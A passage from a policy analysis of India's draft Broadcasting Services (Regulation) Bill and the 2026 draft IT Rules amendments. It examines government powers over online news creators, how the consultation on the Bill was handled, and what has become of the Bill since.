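IFF had a much better argument in the rest of clause 27. The government would nominate the five independent members and set the rules for members' selection and terms. The Council could co-opt any number of extra people, but they could vote only if the government had approved or recommended them. Five officials could therefore become part of a majority without any change to the Act. Clause 29 also let review panels, whose membership the government would set by rule, issue recommendations in the Council's name.

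The draft did not clearly bind the government to the Council's advice, so even a fully independent Council would not have solved the problem. PRS compares this with Britain, where Ofcom, an independent statutory regulator, oversees broadcast content.

### Inspection, seizure and bans

Clause 30 let officials inspect any broadcasting network or service, normally after giving notice. They could also require operators to provide, at their own expense, equipment for "lawful interception or continuous monitoring". IFF traced these powers to a 2011 amendment to the cable law and asked what they would mean for a streaming service or news publisher. A journalist's equipment might be a laptop and phone that also hold messages from her sources, which the draft did not specifically protect.

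IFF's concern about seizure was less immediate. Clause 31 applied only to the services in the Second Schedule, which listed cable and radio. Officials could not have used it to seize the journalist's camera unless the government first added online news to the list. But the government could do that by publishing a notification, without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

Under clause 35, the government could order deletions and apologies, take a channel off air for hours or days, and cancel its registration after repeated breaches. Clause 36(2) let it ban any broadcasting service in an area "in public interest", which is not a ground in Article 19(2). Clause 36 did not require a recommendation from the Council or a hearing before a ban, though the government could have added such steps by rule.

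IFF gave the example of Media One, a Malayalam-language news channel that the government blocked in early 2022 for "security reasons" without disclosing its grounds. The Supreme Court quashed the ban in 2023, citing a chilling effect on the press. The case shows that a court can reverse such an order, but a hearing beforehand still matters because a news channel cannot go back and cover the events it missed.

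### What the 2024 draft reportedly changed

Accounts of the unpublished 2024 draft rely on journalists' reports or leaked copies. ThePrint, in *Centre brings ‘digital news broadcasters’ under broadcast bill but doesn’t define them*, and exchange4media, in *Revised broadcast bill draft exempts news & current affairs from pre-censorship* (2024), both report seeing a copy. MediaNama, a technology news site, checked the text with several sources for an article that Scroll.in republished as *How India’s broadcast bill will muzzle content creators*. The three articles agree on most main points but differ on several details.

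The best-known change was a new category, the "digital news broadcaster". The definition quoted in exchange4media covers anyone who broadcasts news online, including through social media, as part of a systematic business, professional or commercial activity. Clause 20(1) of the 2023 draft had almost the same wording, so it already covered many YouTubers. The new label made it obvious that the Bill applied to them. Fatimah therefore overstates the difference by describing the first draft as aimed at streaming platforms and the second as an expansion to creators.

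The definition of "systematic activity" mattered more. According to The Wire, citing Hindustan Times, it meant any structured or organised activity with "an element of planning, method, continuity or persistence". That definition is broad and would probably include the accountant's weekly blog. Waghre gave ThePrint the example of a travel blogger who posts once about a train accident, and asked whether that post would make her a news broadcaster. Under the reported wording it might, because the travel blog could be the systematic activity and the accident post a part of it.

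The 2023 definition of a "programme" already included "writing", although several outlets reported that MIB had newly extended it to text, including Newslaundry in *‘News influencers’ classified as ‘broadcasters’ in new draft of broadcasting bill*. The significant change was the addition of text to the definitions of broadcasting and of news programmes, which had previously mentioned only audio and visual material. If the reports are right, newsletters and written blogs would have come more clearly under the Bill. However, MediaNama quotes a definition of news without the word "textual".

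Digital news broadcasters would have had to notify the government within a month of the law taking effect. MediaNama found no minimum audience for this duty, while ThePrint considered it unclear whether there was one. By MediaNama's reading, the Bill could also have covered creators who did not cover news, such as a doctor giving advice on nutrition and exercise, if they offered curated programmes and had enough viewers. On that reading, it could have covered the comedian whom clause 2(y) had excluded in 2023.

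MIB made one clear concession by exempting news and current affairs from committee certification. Apar Gupta replied that digital news broadcasters would still need a committee because their channels carry more than news, according to exchange4media's *Draft Broadcasting Bill* (2024). A journalist could upload a flood report at once, but her interview with a novelist might have to wait. CPJ, a press freedom organisation, warned that creators would have to pay for committees to approve their content before they could post it. The cost is a fair concern, but the warning omits the exemption for news. Agrawal reports that MIB also planned to let broadcasters decide who sat on their committees.

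Gupta also warned that unlicensed broadcasters could go to prison for two years, or five for repeated violations. This is hard to reconcile with MIB's statement that it had removed criminal penalties for digital news services that failed to notify. exchange4media reported that the draft still contained criminal penalties for individuals and companies, but did not specify the offences. The disagreement cannot be resolved without the published text.

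Scroll.in's *Broadcast bill may impede free speech, Centre must address concerns* quotes Gupta, who was relying on press reports of the draft, as saying that creators could "only function with the permission of the government". Notifying the government is not strictly the same as asking its permission, but ThePrint reports that registrations would need periodic renewal and that the government could cancel them for repeated breaches. IFF had already found it unclear in 2023 whether those provisions applied to notifications too. If they did, creators would in effect need permission to continue.

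Waghre thought the government might not need to close channels, because repeated and rising fines would push people to censor themselves. A fine of Rs 1 lakh is trivial for a company like Netflix, but a few such fines could cost the journalist more than the videos earned, so dropping a subject would be cheaper.

The 2024 draft also let the government act without dealing with the creator. ThePrint reports that the government could direct internet providers and other intermediaries to make OTT services and digital news broadcasters comply. Nikhil Pahwa, MediaNama's founder, called this the "censorship clause" and said it would let the government have any content blocked for breaking the rules. By MediaNama's reading, social media companies could also face criminal liability for withholding information about users in either category. The 2023 draft had made the OTT operator, and expressly not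 the internet provider, responsible for compliance.

In 2023, IFF complained that the Bill did not make clear whether it would replace Part III of the IT Rules. MediaNama reports that the 2024 draft treated the IT Rules as if the government had issued them under the new Act from the start. By passing it, Parliament would have retroactively given Part III the legal basis that IFF and the publishers in court said it had always lacked.

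## How the broadcasting drafts were consulted on, shelved and followed by new rules

MIB consulted on the Broadcasting Bill twice. In 2023 anyone who read English could download the draft and comment on it. In 2024 MIB gave a revised draft to selected parties, who had to promise not to share it.

### An open consultation in English

MIB published the 2023 draft and its explanatory note only in English, with comments due by 9 December. On 6 December, IFF and well over a hundred journalists, activists and organisations signed Alternative Law Forum's letter to MIB, *Extension of deadline and more inclusive public consultation* (2023). The signatories wanted wider publicity, in-person meetings and a translation of the Bill into every language listed in the Constitution. They pointed out that the government had translated its draft education policy into 22 languages.

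The letter told MIB to follow the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, but none of the requirements it listed concerned translation. The demand for translation was still fair, because the Bill covered cable operators as well as Netflix, and a cable operator in a small town may not be able to follow 48 clauses of legal English.

In its own submission the next day, IFF repeated these demands and asked MIB to allow at least 30 more days, publish the comments and accept counter-comments. That afternoon, Laha Roy (2023), in *Deadline for feedback on Broadcasting Bill extended to January 15*, reported that MIB had extended the deadline in response to requests from stakeholders. The extension added 37 days. IFF's submission probably came too late to influence the decision, although the joint letter may have helped. Access Now, a digital rights group, and the think tank DeepStrat both used the extra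 time, sending comments in January.

### The comments that IFF obtained

MIB did not publish the comments, so in February 2024 IFF requested copies under the RTI Act. It also wrote to MIB separately, asking it to put all the comments online with personal details removed. According to Internet Freedom Foundation (2024), MIB emailed the commenters on 1 March and gave them ten days to consent to disclosure. IFF consented and encouraged its supporters to do the same.

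Later that month, MIB said it needed consent because of the commenters' privacy and intellectual property rights. IFF paid the Rs 934 copying fee and received the 417 pages in April.

The privacy concern was reasonable for individuals, who may not have expected MIB to pass on their letters, but MIB could have dealt with most of it by removing personal details. The intellectual property argument is weaker. Copyright may protect the wording of a submission, but people who write to a ministry about a bill want to influence the law, not sell the text.

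IFF concluded that the set was incomplete because it lacked several comments that organisations had published themselves. Some commenters may have missed the ten-day deadline, so this does not prove that MIB hid unwelcome comments. But MIB had little reason to protect the privacy of documents that their writers had put online. It could have avoided the problem by announcing in November 2023 that it would publish every response.

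The seven submissions summarised in IFF's post all contain complaints about unclear or overly broad provisions. Access Now, DeepStrat and two internet industry groups, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) and CCAOI, objected to regulating streaming like cable television. Industry and civil society also agreed that the Bill left too much to later rules. CCAOI counted nearly 64 matters that the draft delegated to the executive. Both industry groups wanted the Bill to state principles for those rules, and Access Now complained that the executive could shape the law without parliamentary oversight.

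IAMAI, CCAOI and Access Now disagreed about the alternative to the Bill. IAMAI wanted both streaming and news kept out of the Bill because the IT Rules, 2021 already covered them. CCAOI wanted to keep the Inter-Departmental Committee from those rules instead of creating a Broadcast Advisory Council. Access Now criticised the Bill partly because its three tiers copied the IT Rules, which publishers were challenging in court. The industry groups were willing to accept the existing system, while Access Now, like IFF, doubted that it was constitutional. The industry comments therefore support IFF's case against the Bill but not its case against Part III of the IT Rules.

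News organisations also differed in their priorities. The Indian Newspaper Society asked MIB to exempt websites run by newspaper publishers, which would have helped its members but left journalists with their own YouTube channels subject to the Bill. DIGIPUB, an association of independent news organisations and journalists, was worried about those journalists.

IFF's summary also makes the response look somewhat more hostile than it was. DeepStrat (2024) began by commending MIB for consulting the public and said the ministry had "delivered a simplified law". IFF reported the think tank's criticisms but not this praise. None of the seven submissions came from a television broadcaster, although television companies had the most obvious interest in putting their streaming rivals under the same rules.

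### Watermarked copies for selected parties

In July 2024 MIB circulated about 14 watermarked copies of a revised draft, according to The Wire's *Broadcast Bill* (2024). Watermarks can help trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Deccan Herald reported that recipients also had to sign an undertaking not to share the text.

The consultation policy allows meetings in any form, so MIB could argue that it was free to discuss a working draft with a few companies and publish a final one before going to the cabinet. But this would not explain why the draft had to be secret. The draft created a category for online journalists, who had to learn about it from leaks while the chosen recipients could suggest changes.

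Members of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, asked about the Bill that summer. On 26 July, Jawhar Sircar asked how the government had responded to journalists' objections and how it would avoid overlap with rules under the IT Act. Ashwini Vaishnaw was well placed to answer because he was by then the minister for both MIB and MeitY. His reply, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Proposed Broadcasting Law* (2024), said only that the government had published the 2023 draft for comment and that the Bill was "still at the drafting stage".

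On 2 August Sircar asked whether the government had revised the Bill and which other democracies had committees to certify content before broadcast. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Issues Regarding Broadcasting Bill* (2024) records a single answer from L. Murugan, the junior minister, to all six parts of the question. Murugan mentioned the 2023 draft, said that consultation was under way and repeated that the Bill was at the drafting stage. Another member, Mohammed Nadimul Haque, asked what the ministry had done to include the public and civil society. The ministry's *Application of Clause 20 of the Draft Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill* (2024) contains almost the same reply.

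Nothing in these replies is clearly false, but the answer to Sircar's yes-or-no question was yes. MIB later acknowledged in writing that it had updated parts of the Bill and shared them.

On 12 August news broke that MIB had asked recipients to return their copies. MIB then posted a statement on X saying it was working on the Bill, would accept comments until 15 October and would publish "a fresh draft" after detailed consultations. MIB attached the 2023 draft and did not mention the July version. Newslaundry (2024) cites an Indian Express report in which a confused stakeholder asked which version to comment on.

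MIB was in effect asking for comments on a text it had already revised. A news publisher could have spent weeks objecting to compulsory certification of news, which the July draft had reportedly dropped.

IFF complained that MIB had left the public "in the dark yet again" about its reasons and which provisions it was reconsidering. Apar Gupta was more positive. According to WebJosh (2024), he thanked everyone who had reported on the draft and educated others about it.

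### A request for the secret draft

Anjali Bhardwaj, a transparency activist, used the RTI Act to ask for the July text, the names of the recipients, the undertaking they had signed and the records authorising the sharing. In a reply quoted by The Wire, MIB acknowledged that it had updated parts of the Bill and shared them with "certain participants". It refused to release the records, citing two exemptions.

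Section 8(1)(d) of the RTI Act protects commercial confidences, trade secrets and intellectual property if disclosure would harm a third party's competitive position. It might cover a streaming company's unpublished subscriber figures, but it fits a draft law badly, because the government wrote the draft and it was not a commercial product. Withholding the recipients' names is also hard to justify, since a company would be unlikely to lose customers if people knew it had received a copy. Bhardwaj objected that MIB had not identified the third party or shown how disclosure would harm it.

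Section 8(1)(e) protects information held in a fiduciary relationship, which roughly means in trust for another person, as a lawyer holds a client's papers. MIB wrote the draft and gave it to the recipients, so it did not hold the draft in trust for them. The exemption might protect confidential material that they sent back, but Bhardwaj had not asked for that.

Neither exemption applies when the larger public interest justifies disclosure. MIB quoted this condition but gave no sign of having considered whether it was met. MIB had also already shown the draft to outsiders, so it could not convincingly have made the more natural argument that officials need room to change a draft before outsiders see it.

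In a second request, Bhardwaj asked whether MIB had withdrawn either version of the Bill. Deccan Herald reported that she received no specific answer and planned to appeal.

### Is the Bill dead?

In late 2024 the press, including Storyboard18 in *I&B Ministry 'suspends' work on draft Broadcasting Bill*, reported that MIB had stopped work on the Bill. MIB has not announced a withdrawal. Storyboard18 also reported that a parliamentary committee, worried that outdated legislation still governed cable television, called for "timely enactment" of the Bill and asked for a timeline. In March 2025, Storyboard18 reported, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked MIB to review all the comments it had received.

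The last clear official statement came on 5 December 2025, when Murugan told the Rajya Sabha that the government had examined all the suggestions. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Press Releases* lists it under a title that includes "Stakeholder Consultations Over". Saket Gokhale, the member who had raised the matter, had also asked about the watermarked copies, the recipients' names and any differences between the drafts. According to Nagar's *Broadcast Bill Not Dead* (2025), Murugan did not directly answer those questions.

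Nagar's article presents the reply as confirmation that MIB was making extensive revisions, but the words it quotes do not confirm this, because a ministry can finish examining comments and then do nothing.

Later documents suggest that the Bill had become less urgent. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology gave it a separate section in its 2025 report on MIB's budget. The contents page of the committee's 2026 report, *Demands for Grants (2026-27)*, lists a different broadcasting bill but not this one.

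The Bill was meant to replace both the 1995 cable law and the guidelines for the broadcasting sector, but MIB has found a way to do part of this without the Bill. In June 2026 it published draft rules under the Telecommunications Act, 2023 that would merge six sets of guidelines, including those for satellite television and FM radio. It took comments until 27 July, according to ANI's *Draft Telecom Rules 2026 Streamline TV & Radio* (2026). The guidelines that IANS lists do not cover streaming or online news. If MIB adopts the rules, television and radio companies will get much of the simplification that the Bill promised, and MIB will have one less reason to revive it.

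As of early December 2026, MIB does not appear to have published the new draft it promised. The Bill is inactive, though it has not officially been dropped.

### The draft IT Rules of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed amendments to the IT Rules, 2021 that would regulate some of the same people as the Broadcasting Bill. One amendment would apply Part III of the rules to news and current affairs posted by users who are not publishers. It would extend MIB's blocking powers to their posts, according to South First (2026). Another would let the Inter-Departmental Committee consider matters the ministry refers to it, as well as complaints.

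Suppose a commuter films a flooded underpass and posts the video with a comment about the city's drains. She is not a news publisher, but her post could count as current affairs. Under the draft, the ministry could send the post to the committee even if nobody had complained, and the government could then order the platform to block it.

The government had prepared for this change by amending the rules that divide work between ministries. According to the Standing Committee's 2026 report, MIB became responsible for the content of digital news "publishers" in 2020. In July 2023 the government changed the entry to "News and current affairs content on online platforms", which applies regardless of who posts the content. These rules only decide which ministry handles a subject, so MIB still needed a legal power to block users' posts.

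Rule 3(4) of the March draft would also require platforms to follow MeitY's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines as part of the "due diligence" on which safe harbour depends. Until then, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*.

MeitY initially allowed 15 days for comments, until 14 April. Khaitan & Co (2026) gave the deadline as 16 April and Human Rights Watch later gave it as 29 April, so MeitY seems to have extended it. A 29 April deadline would make the consultation 30 days long, which is short for a change that could affect anyone who posts about current affairs.

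IFF objected the day the draft appeared. It warned that rule 3(4) would give MeitY sweeping power to issue binding instruments and would effectively make safe harbour depend on following them, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026).

SFLC.in noted that the government must lay rules under the IT Act before Parliament for 30 days, while a ministry can issue an advisory without doing so. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) argued that rule 3(4) goes beyond the IT Act because it gives advisories the force of rules without that step. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) called on MeitY to withdraw the draft immediately.

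MeitY said it wanted an "Open, Safe, Trusted and Accountable Internet" and more effective oversight of online content. In its notice, which TaxGuru reproduces, the ministry described the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty. The claim about legal certainty has some merit, because a platform may not know how seriously to take an advisory that has no stated legal effect.

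The changes go beyond clarification. Rule 3(4) would add a penalty where none existed, and the Part III amendment would extend the rules on publishers to people they had not clearly covered. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* also calls the changes substantive. MeitY can make a particular advisory binding on platforms by turning it into a rule and laying it before Parliament.

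The March draft would reach more people than the 2024 draft of the Broadcasting Bill, which reportedly applied to news posted as part of a "systematic" activity. The commuter's single video would probably have escaped the Bill but could fall under the amended rules. But the Bill would have required much more of those it covered. MeitY's notice does not mention users having to notify the government, appoint complaints officers or form committees. The government would act through the platform instead, and a user might learn of the rules only when her post disappeared. MeitY could also adopt its amendments by notification, without the vote in Parliament that the Bill needed. IFF does not appear to have made this comparison, and its reported objections in March focused on binding advisories.

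It is unclear whether any part of the March draft was in force by early December 2026. Rule 3(4) was still a proposal in August, when an official told Hindustan Times that MeitY might notify it on its own. Two other measures from 2026 are easy to confuse with the draft. The amendment on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February, before MeitY published the draft, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas & Co.'s *Legislative Update* (2026). In May the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) used the existing rules to authorise its joint secretary for films to send platforms notices about unlawful information.

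MeitY was still issuing advisories in December. One asked platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect them, along with the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory did not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act. It would help users challenge removals, and rule 3(4) would give platforms a strong reason to follow it. But MeitY could withdraw the advisory as easily as it issued it, so users would be safer with a rule.
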